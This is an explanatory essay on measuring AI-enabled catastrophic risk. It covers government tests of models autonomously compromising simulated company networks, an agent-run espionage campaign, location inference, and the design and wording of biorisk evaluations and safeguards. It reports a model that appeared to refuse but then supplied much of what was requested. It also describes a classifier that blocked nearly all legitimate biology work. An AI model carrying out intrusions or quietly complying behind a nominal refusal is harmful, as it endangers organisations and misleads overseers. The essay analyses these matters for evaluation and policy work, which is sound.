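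It also helps to turn the question around and ask how high the added probability must be before a safeguard is worth its cost:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (share of added risk removed × deaths × value of preventing one death)

Righetti values each prevented death at $8.75 million, based on US government practice. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year, including the value of the useful research it blocks, and removes half of the added risk. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the safeguard is worth its cost if AI adds more than about 0.009 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. Righetti estimates that AI adds roughly 1 percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10. Even the bottom of that range is about ten times the break-even value, so the safeguard is worth its cost anywhere in the range.

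If the safeguard costs $50 billion a year instead, the break-even value is 0.46 points. The safeguard would still be worth it at his central estimate but not at the bottom of his range. The reviewers' medians imply an addition of 0.5 points, which is barely above break-even, so better evidence about how many people would attempt an attack could change the decision.

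## When the model carries out the steps itself

Righetti's estimate starts with the number of people who could do the work, but that number matters less when a model does the work itself. Someone who uses an AI agent to break into a computer network still needs a target, money and a motive, but may not need to understand any of the steps.

Computer intrusion suits an agent better than most serious harms do, because failures usually show within seconds and the agent can try again with little effort and no new materials. The agent also carries out the steps itself, so the attempt doesn't depend on a person's skill in following correct instructions by hand.

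### Which stage the model makes cheap

Security specialists have long divided an attack on a network into stages. A widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's goal. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses these stages to examine which resource-intensive parts of an attack could take far fewer resources with a model.

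Researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They used records of past breaches and estimates from experts to find the bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most time, money or skill. The last step is to test a model on those bottlenecks. The tests should measure how much time the model saves, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets.

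The chances of success at each stage multiply, but the costs add up:

total cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + c₇

Suppose a telescope mirror takes 100 hours to make, including 60 for polishing and five for coating. A machine that does 90% of the polishing saves 54 hours, while one that does all of the coating saves only five. Similarly, a model could be very good at a short stage of an attack and hardly reduce the total work. Help with a stage matters even more if it requires a skill that the attacker can't learn or hire, because the attack was previously impossible for that person.

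This question is more useful than how good a model is at hacking in general. The 2025 results are now mostly of historical interest, since the model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of 50 challenges. It often made small errors in long commands or kept trying slight variations of an approach that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues inferred the possible savings from the share of challenges solved, rather than measuring the hours or money saved at each stage.

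### The 32-step attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which a model must complete a chain of 32 steps to gain full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the chain. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help.

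The first model to finish did so in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Reported | Runs that finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
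| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not stated |

If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% to finish six in ten. A gain of about two percentage points per step would double the number of complete attacks. With ten runs per version, chance would produce an improvement at least this large about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so the improvement is probably real.

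The steps probably weren't equally hard. A model that averaged 16 steps with the same chance of success at each would finish about one run in five, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. A few difficult steps that stopped it nearly every time would explain this, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* added results for models that anyone can download. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether models stall because one step is too hard or because they can't follow a long plan.

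The two explanations imply different risks. A fresh start may be enough for a model that loses track of its plan, but if the model lacks a skill, more attempts at the same step won't help, however cheap they are. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model, which didn't get as far as GLM-5.2.

A stalled attack may also not have to start over. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model built on another model's progress, which saved time and money. A test that gives each model a fresh network would miss this.

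AISI's 32-step network also had no active defenders, and the models lost nothing by setting off alarms. An intruder who gets an error message knows that a command has failed, but one whose command works may not know that somebody has noticed. If *d* is the chance of being noticed at each step, and being noticed ends the attack, the formula for equally hard steps becomes:

P(finish) = (p × (1 − d))ⁿ

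If each step carried a 2% chance of being noticed, a model that would otherwise finish six runs in ten would finish about three. Defenders who noticed an attempt might also fix the weakness it had used, so a second attempt would take more work and be less likely to succeed.

### A network with no planned route

AISI next built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with help from security specialists. It had stronger protections, and AISI did not plant a way through. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

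On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the simulation in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

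The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the harder simulated attack. In July it had the best result on the 32-step attack, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Its lead on that attack was a poor guide to how it would do on the harder one.

The jump from never to always also looks larger than the underlying improvement. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on its tests, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges differ from AISI's network, but a moderate gain on many separate tasks can plausibly decide whether a model completes a long chain of steps.

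The models received only an objective. In AISI's words, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned from different systems. They could discover many of the relevant facts by trying things, so they did not need to know them all in advance. A question-and-answer test would miss much of this ability because it measures what a model already knows.

The result has serious limits. The models' safeguards were off, and so was one standard network protection, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Automated protection software was running, but no human or AI team responded to the intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most real ones. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had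 no login details.

In a threat chain, these gaps are missing factors:

P(attack succeeds) = P(getting in) × P(taking control once inside) × P(not being stopped)

Zero Energy mainly measured the middle factor, and only in one unusual network. Even if that factor were 100%, an attacker with a 5% chance of getting in and a 50% chance of not being stopped would succeed 2.5% of the time. The attacker would probably fail against any one organisation but would average 25 successes across 1,000 of them, and an agent can repeat its work much more easily than a team of people can.

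Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. He also expected downloadable models to have similar abilities during 2027.

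A month earlier, the NCSC's chief executive had said that attacks would increase because AI can find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, rather than because it had invented new kinds of attack (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). The Zero Energy models did devise new techniques for the problems they met, so novelty may matter more in future. For now, attackers may not need new techniques, since so many networks have old weaknesses.

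### What real attackers have used models for

Records of misuse are less alarming than the simulations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted almost 14,000 recorded actions using a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

Claude gave most of its help early in an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to write malicious software, but only 54 used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Four mostly late-stage categories together made up 8.7% of recorded actions, and the emphasis on early stages was stable throughout the year.

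Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same research, puts more weight on a shift to the later stages. Two modest changes give this some support. Between the two halves of the year, use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing (tricking people into giving access) fell by 8.6%.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose much faster, from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their rating is a judgement of how concerning an account is, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed. It adds scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying the scores would give zero to someone who had built working malicious software but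 had no known victim. Adding them is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but the total can't be used as a probability in a threat chain.

Counting techniques isn't enough to judge risk either. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored spying campaign that used 30 techniques. The median account in the study used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign received the maximum risk score because its operators had built a system in which Claude did most of the work and needed human input at only a few key moments. The techniques were fairly ordinary, and the danger came from having an agent connect them.

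That is strong evidence that such attacks are possible, but weak evidence that they are common. The study covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and had enough detail about. It also ends in March 2026, before any model had finished the 32-step attack. Attackers may take time to start using what models can do.

### Finding people from fragments

An agent can also combine scattered facts. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the cost of paying an analyst to sift through the available data protects many people from being located more than secrecy does. Anthropic tested how far models could replace that analyst.

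In the first test, models read invented social media posts and tried to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were often repetitive and artificial, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting how they would do with real accounts.

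In the second task, models had to identify where 6,000 photographs were taken. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km. The best players of an online geography game had a median error of 151 km on a similar task with different photographs.

The third test is the most informative about how models combine facts, because Anthropic examined why they succeeded. It gave them a week of public posts by each of 1,697 people, from an anonymised 2010 collection, and asked where each person lived. The best model's median error was about 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. For 135 people, at least one of six models reliably guessed a location within a kilometre of home. Of these people, 95 had revealed their location by naming places, and Anthropic thought another 23 were mostly lucky guesses. The models located the other 17 from indirect hints, such as dialect and local events.

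The models could often find the right metropolitan area, but they precisely located only about 1% of people from indirect hints alone. Anthropic expects them to do better with several rounds of investigation and without the privacy limits it placed on their searches. But more clues can mislead, as when two models followed a surname to a family's home region and placed the person about 90 km from where they lived.

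Unlike a failed attempt to break into a network, a wrong location produces no error message. Someone looking for one person would usually get a wrong answer and might not know it. A government screening a million accounts could tolerate many more mistakes. If the 1% rate held, it would precisely locate 10,000 people from indirect hints alone, though it would still have to work out which locations were correct.

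### Does harm still take many accurate facts?

Serious harm through computer intrusion still takes many correct steps, and a single alarming answer is still weak evidence that a model can complete them all. But this is much less reassuring than it was in 2023, when a person had to collect the facts, notice the errors and put everything in order. In AISI's tests, the agent does all three. The number of steps is now an obstacle for the model rather than for a person, and the better models have been overcoming it.

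For the same change to reach biology, machines would have to take over the laboratory work. A harmless example shows how much that could matter. Suppose each of three steps in making a mirror requires making the right decision and carrying it out well. A beginner has a 20% chance of doing the first and a 30% chance of doing the second. A chatbot raises the chance of a right decision to 60%, and a polishing machine raises the chance of carrying it out well to 90%.

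| Help available | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.02% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 0.6% |
| Chatbot and machine | 54% | 16% |

If the steps are independent, the machine makes success 27 times as likely for someone who already has the chatbot. An uplift trial in which people do all the practical work would not measure that gain.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to both sides. Automation might have supplied the practical skills that participants turned to videos to learn, but a machine would also have repeated the models' mistakes about DNA sequences and materials, and more precisely than a person would. Both automation and better models would therefore be needed.

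Getting feedback is a harder problem, because living cells take time to grow. If each attempt takes two weeks, a machine can make only 26 a year in sequence. It could run many at once, but then it couldn't use the results of one to plan the others. It may also be unable to tell why an attempt failed.

A model can sometimes make up for having few attempts by practising in a simulation. In another of Anthropic's September tests, models had 12 simulated launches to develop flight software for a drone. Claude Opus 5, which did best, wrote its own small physics model to check its work before using up a launch. Writing such a model is much harder for a living cell than for a small aircraft.

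Automation wouldn't remove the need for materials either. Anthropic notes that access to materials and manufacturing equipment still constrains people who want to build weapons, even when a model can write the software. Someone without a laboratory would have to buy the machines or send the work to a company that could review the order.

These obstacles may not be permanent, and the network tests can't show how quickly they might disappear. Researchers could learn more by giving an agent control of laboratory equipment and a harmless task with many steps, then counting how often it finishes without a person stepping in.

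## How evaluations and safeguards are designed around the whole chain

Most tests of dangerous abilities cover only a small part of a threat chain, whereas giving an agent a whole laboratory project would test many steps at once. Anthropic says its chemical and biological tests of Claude Mythos 5 examined whether people could get help through long, multi-step tasks, rather than in a single prompt and response. It also used sets of separate questions, which a computer can grade and which make it easy to compare models.

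| Test | What it covers | What a low score suggests | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | separate facts | the model lacks basic knowledge | the model knows textbook material |
| Troubleshooting questions | single practical problems | the model would advise poorly in a laboratory | the model can match experts on separate problems |
| Long-form and agentic tasks | several linked steps on a computer | the model can't do that part of the work alone | the model might do that part with little human help |
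| Expert red teaming | whatever stages the experts choose | these experts didn't find dangerous help | the model can give dangerous help to someone as skilled as they are |
| Uplift trials | people and the model together | the model adds little for such people in that time | the model improves such people's work on that task |

### From single questions to long tasks

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological tests for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of the public question sets, models already scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

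Ho and Berg concluded that a poor score on such a test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is highly ambiguous. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 models could help a novice, and 19 of those 20 score well on the test, but so do 48 of the 80 harmless models.

chance that a high scorer is dangerous = 19 ÷ (19 + 48) = 28%

chance that a low scorer is dangerous = 1 ÷ (1 + 32) = 3%

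Before the quiz, any given model had a 20% chance of being dangerous. A high score barely raises that chance, but a low score brings it close to zero, so the quiz works as a rule-out evaluation. Once the quiz is saturated, harmless models score as well as dangerous ones, and a high score gives the evaluator no information.

Some of the questions were also poor stand-ins for real work. Ho and Berg thought one popular set read like a science quiz. Another required models to find errors that the test's writers had inserted into published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

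A low score rules out danger only if the model tried to answer. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared them with older models. One of the older models, Claude Opus 4, had refused more than 90% of the questions on one test. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions, gets 8 right and refuses the rest. Its score is 8% if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong and 80% if the evaluator ignores them. The first figure could badly underestimate the model's knowledge, and the second could overestimate it if the model refused the hardest questions.

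The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to develop, has 322 questions about practical work, especially finding out why an experiment has failed, and some include images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, more than any expert who took the test, though most experts answered only some of the questions. Anthropic reports 56% for Mythos 5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

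Ho and Berg considered this test much more informative than the other public ones because it is designed to test practical knowledge. A model that scores 56% can probably give better advice on a single laboratory problem than many specialists. The score doesn't measure whether a beginner would describe the problem correctly, recognise the 44% of answers that are wrong or carry out the advice. Novices with models did far better on tests like this one than in a laboratory.

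The test also no longer works well as a warning. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, but its recent models have all scored more than twice that. The company therefore learns almost nothing when another model reaches the threshold.

Long-form tasks cover more of the chain because the parts of an answer have to fit together. Anthropic uses two such tasks, in which a model designs a complex virology process end to end, and regards a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one and 0.91 on the other. Its overall result counts as notable if one high score is enough or if the two are averaged (0.84), but not if both scores must exceed 0.80. Anthropic considered these results alongside its other evidence and kept its protections.

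A score of 0.80 means 80% of the points on a rubric, so the missing 20% could include a critical failure, as it did in Ana's plan for a telescope mirror. A low score is more informative, because if a model gets half of a design wrong, the user must be able to repair it.

In agentic tasks, the model uses software tools as well as writing an answer. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on SecureBio's set of three such tasks, which follow steps along a possible path to harm. Counting only its refusals would have made the model seem safer than it was. It partly or completely refused in 23% of the attempts at one task, but it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On another set of tasks, it sometimes declined, proposed a safer alternative and then supplied much of what the original request had asked for.

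In another of Anthropic's agentic tests, models design biological sequences from a small set of measurements. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". It compares models with 57 leading people in the field, and in one of its eight attempts, Mythos 5 produced a design that beat their best. A model that did badly would be poor at designing anything new in biology, but doing well shows skill at only one stage of the chain.

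### Tests that involve people

Red teaming can reach any part of the chain because the experts decide what to ask next. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours talking with early versions of GPT-5.5. The models often discussed concepts but withheld practical details. SecureBio thought this probably limited how much the models could help novices, but that an experienced person might still use them to identify bottlenecks and choose a research direction. A test with fixed answers would probably not have revealed that difference.

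When testers get dangerous help from a model, they show that someone can get it, but not how often other people would. A failed session shows less, because an attacker could spend months on what the testers tried for 22 hours. The result also depends on the testers' ability. The more expertise Anthropic's chemists had, the more they got from Mythos 5, so a panel of leading specialists may find help that a novice never would.

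An uplift trial deals with this problem by adding a comparison group. In Anthropic's chemical trial of Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. A clear difference between the groups shows that the model helped people like these with that task. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the groups may have been too small, as in RAND's study of 15 teams, or the trial may have ended before the help could matter.

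Anthropic combined all these methods to judge whether Mythos 5 could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. It decided that the model fell short but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Evidence that the model could replace these experts included its strong results on design tasks and the exercise in which general biologists outperformed specialists in plant disease.

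The evidence against came mostly from watching people use the model on long projects. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, tended to accept the user's framing, and missed how errors compound over a multi-step programme. Separate questions couldn't have revealed that last weakness. Anthropic expects better prompting and software to fix some of the model's other faults, such as forgetting constraints during long sessions, so the judgement may not hold for the same model used more skilfully.

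### The Biothreat Benchmark

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (2025), Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues tried to build a set of questions around the whole chain. Most of them work at Nemesys Insights, which also helped Amazon with its trial. They found five faults in existing benchmarks and designed a remedy for each.

| Fault in existing tests | Remedy |
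|---|---|
| Questions miss parts of the threat and the links between them | a map of the chain, divided into categories, elements, tasks and queries, from which the questions come |
| Tests treat all attackers as equally capable | questions relevant to several kinds of attacker |
| Tests cover only biology, though important stages involve other skills | practical and organisational questions, and graders who know how covert groups operate |
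| Tests ask whether answers are right, not whether the model adds anything | a preference for questions that ordinary search tools can't answer |
| Tests use harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones | questions about the real ones, with no answer key to leak |

The fifth fault comes from the stand-ins that developers use to avoid spreading dangerous information. The public material on a stand-in organism may differ in amount and kind from the material on the real one, so a model could do well on the stand-in and badly on the real one, or the reverse.

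The finished set has 1,010 open-ended questions. In a pilot, Ackerman and colleagues put them to a downloadable model. They withheld its name because it refused so few requests that publicising its performance might have helped someone misuse it. They discarded refusals and a few absurd answers, including some that mistook a bacterium for a vegetable, which left 942 answers for 15 experts to grade.

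Each expert graded about 200 to 400 answers on five scales: accuracy, completeness, novelty, the danger of making the answer public, and the chance that an ordinary user would accept it without trying again or looking elsewhere. Few other tests include the last scale, which is useful because a wrong answer hinders an attacker most when the attacker believes it. If an expert rates an answer 2 out of 10 for accuracy and 90% for acceptance, the user would probably build the mistake into their plan.

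This is a clear improvement on a quiz, because low grades at one stage and high grades at another would show a developer where its model helps most. But the experts still graded each answer separately, so even covering every stage of the chain didn't test whether the stages fit together. If a chatbot gives good advice about grinding a 20 cm mirror and then good advice about coating a 30 cm one, both answers deserve full marks, even though the coating advice is for a different size of mirror. Anthropic's testers saw a similar problem in Mythos 5, which gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantity in different sessions.

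The preference for questions that search engines can't answer also means that the benchmark won't measure most of the help a model gives by finding, selecting and ordering public facts.

Grading is also slow. Fifteen experts grading 200 to 400 answers each make 3,000 to 6,000 judgements for one model. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks could hardly repeat this for each one, and would probably need to reserve it for models that had done unusually well on quicker tests.

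### What outsiders can check

Outside experts can judge a public question set by reading the questions, but they know little about most other tests. Ho and Berg wrote that they mostly had to take developers' claims on trust, even those of the developers that had published the most. In June 2025 they found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published anything about biological tests.

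Secrecy is sometimes necessary, since a detailed rubric for a weapon plan would help someone write one. But Ho and Berg pointed out that developers also left out details that seemed harmless, such as how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities. For example, Anthropic didn't explain the scoring scale for Claude Opus 4's planning trial, though doing so would not have helped an attacker. Anthropic associated a fivefold uplift with significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%, and readers couldn't tell whether scores could exceed 100%.

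McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It is a checklist in six parts:

- which threat model the test relates to, and what results would rule a dangerous ability in or out;
- how many questions there are, and who or what grades them;
- which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its abilities;
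- how the model scored, and how uncertain the score is;
- how people or some other baseline did on the same test;
- what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and who disagreed.

The first part requires a developer to connect each test to a chain of events. A developer that reports a score of 56% on a virology test must also explain what that score means for a particular kind of attacker. The last part requires the developer to state which results would have proved it wrong and whether it chose them in advance, which makes an awkward result harder to explain away. The developer must also state how much time it allowed to interpret the results before release. That time is often short. For example, SecureBio had early versions of GPT-5.5 for only about a week.

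The standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could get a high mark for fully describing a badly designed quiz, though readers could then see that the quiz was bad. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, no model report met all the reporting criteria when McCaslin and colleagues applied them.

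When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers would then know that someone competent had checked, for example, whether the 18 critical items in a protocol trial were really critical, without learning what the items were. Readers would still have to trust the checker, but the checker would have less reason than the developer to want a low score.

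Governments are especially important in evaluating models' knowledge of nuclear weapons because much of the relevant information is secret. A private tester may not know whether an answer is correct, and a developer can't lawfully compile the correct answers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, employs people who know these answers. In its March 2025 post on red teaming, Anthropic said the agency was evaluating Claude's nuclear and radiological knowledge in a classified environment. This probably produces better judgements than a company could make alone, but the public sees even less of the evidence than it does in biology.

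### How developers word their thresholds

A test result matters only in relation to a threshold, the level of ability at which a developer promises stronger protections. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* compares the wording of five developers' policies, dated 2023 to 2026, with 2025 draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The texts all address the whole chain. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework covers the development, preparation and execution of an attack, and NIST's draft refers to a "chain of tasks to realize harm". They differ more on the baseline for judging how much risk a model adds. Meta compares its model with textbooks, the internet and existing AI, so it measures something close to marginal risk, which shrinks as other developers' models improve.

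Only Amazon's text explicitly requires reliability for CBRN weapons, while Meta's and NIST's apply the idea only to cyberattacks. But an unreliable model can still be dangerous, and it can do more damage than a reliable one if many more people use it. If unreliable help gives 10,000 people a 1% chance of success each, about 100 of them will succeed. If reliable help gives 50 people an 80% chance each, about 40 will.

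Amazon also requires its model to exceed several other criteria together, including expert-level instruction and material uplift. Each added condition is another way for a dangerous model to fall just short of the threshold. The scientific instruction condition hardly matters, though. A conversation meets it if any answer contains both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a scientific one, such as "gram", so a conversation about baking bread could qualify. In Amazon's trial, at least 96% of the plans written with the model met this condition in every domain, so it did little to distinguish them.

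Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | individuals or groups with a basic technical background | a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates |
| What the model must do | significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, from design to use |
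| Scale of harm | serious potential for catastrophic damage | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Stated baseline | none | the best AI models of 2023 |

Separating the two thresholds makes sense because the attackers lack different things. Someone copying a known weapon mostly lacks knowledge and skill that many other people have. A team designing a new one has plenty of skilled people and may lack only an expert it can't recruit. A test of basic laboratory advice is therefore relevant to the first threshold but nearly useless for the second.

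Anthropic revised the second threshold in May 2026, saying the new wording would better track the threat model of concern. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi called this a weakening. He argued that the new wording counts only the replacement of world-leading specialists, which treats their scarcity as the only bottleneck and ignores the many smaller barriers that together also protect the public.

The arithmetic supports him. If a model raised a team's chance of success by a fifth at each of nine ordinary steps, the chance of completing all nine would rise about fivefold (1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2), without the model replacing a single specialist. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, even though it could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially increase their chances of success. To its credit, Anthropic still added new restrictions on advanced biology to the public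 version of the model. But a threshold is little help in deciding on safeguards if the developer has to override it to act sensibly.

Every policy uses words such as "significantly" that leave room for argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve developers below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Some vagueness is hard to avoid. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. A developer could still give a probability and a scale of harm, as Righetti did, and let others dispute them.

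### What to withhold when each piece is harmless

If most of the facts in a dangerous project are harmless alone, a model that refused to provide any of them would be useless for ordinary science. The keystone principle from government secrecy suggests guarding only the few steps that people can't manage without help.

Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, eight easy and two hard. With a model's help, a person has a 90% chance of completing each easy step and a 70% chance of completing each hard one. Without the model, those chances are 80% and 10%.

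| Where the model helps | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Every step | 21% |
| Only the two hard steps | 8% |
| Every step except one hard step | 3% |
| Only the eight easy steps | 0.4% |

Withholding help with the eight easy steps cuts the chance of success from 21% to 8%, while withholding help with the two hard ones cuts it to 0.4%. Guarding only the hard steps also lets students and doctors get answers to the ordinary questions they mostly ask.

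The approach depends on knowing which steps are hard for which people, since a step that stops a novice may be routine for a biologist. Withholding help also works only if the person can't get the same help elsewhere. If another company's model could raise the chance of success at each hard step to 60%, withholding help at those steps would reduce the overall chance only from 21% to about 15%. An attacker might also find a route that avoids those steps. A developer can't publish a precise list of what it guards, because attackers would learn from it what to concentrate on.

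Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a much broader initial rule. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, launched with almost all biology blocked. When a classifier detected a biology request, the system passed it to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but thought that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

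Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Roughly, the system now blocks clearly harmful requests, requests with both peaceful and harmful uses, and a margin of requests that are very likely harmless. It allows clearly harmless ones. The August update mainly narrowed the margin. People can now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions.

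We can learn almost nothing about safety from the resulting 85% drop in blocked biology requests. Suppose 100 of every 10 million biology requests come from people planning harm, and the old classifier caught 95 of them while also blocking 100,000 legitimate requests. If the new classifier blocks 15,000 legitimate requests, the total falls by 85% whether it catches 95 harmful requests or only 20. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would generally still catch harmful and dual-use content, but didn't publish how often the classifier misses it.

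SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. It measures how often the model gets each kind wrong. If a developer published both results before and after a change, readers could see whether the model now refuses fewer legitimate prompts but answers more that it should refuse, although the test would still judge each prompt separately.

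The safeguards still hinder researchers considerably. Anthropic acknowledges that the public version isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development, because it blocks dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. These are whole fields rather than a few hard steps, and much of the work in them saves lives. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only the request may not be able to tell such a project from a harmful one, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A safeguard that checks messages one at a time can also miss a harmful project whose individual requests all look ordinary.

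Verifying users can partly make up for this. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions a biology access programme that the company developed with the US government. A vaccine laboratory can then get help with hard steps that is unavailable in the public version. This approach disadvantages legitimate users who are hard to verify, such as a student at a little-known university, and a verified user could still misuse the access or lose control of the account.

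These safeguards don't protect a stolen model. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by copying the model. The state would then have help with every step, including the ones Anthropic most wants to guard.
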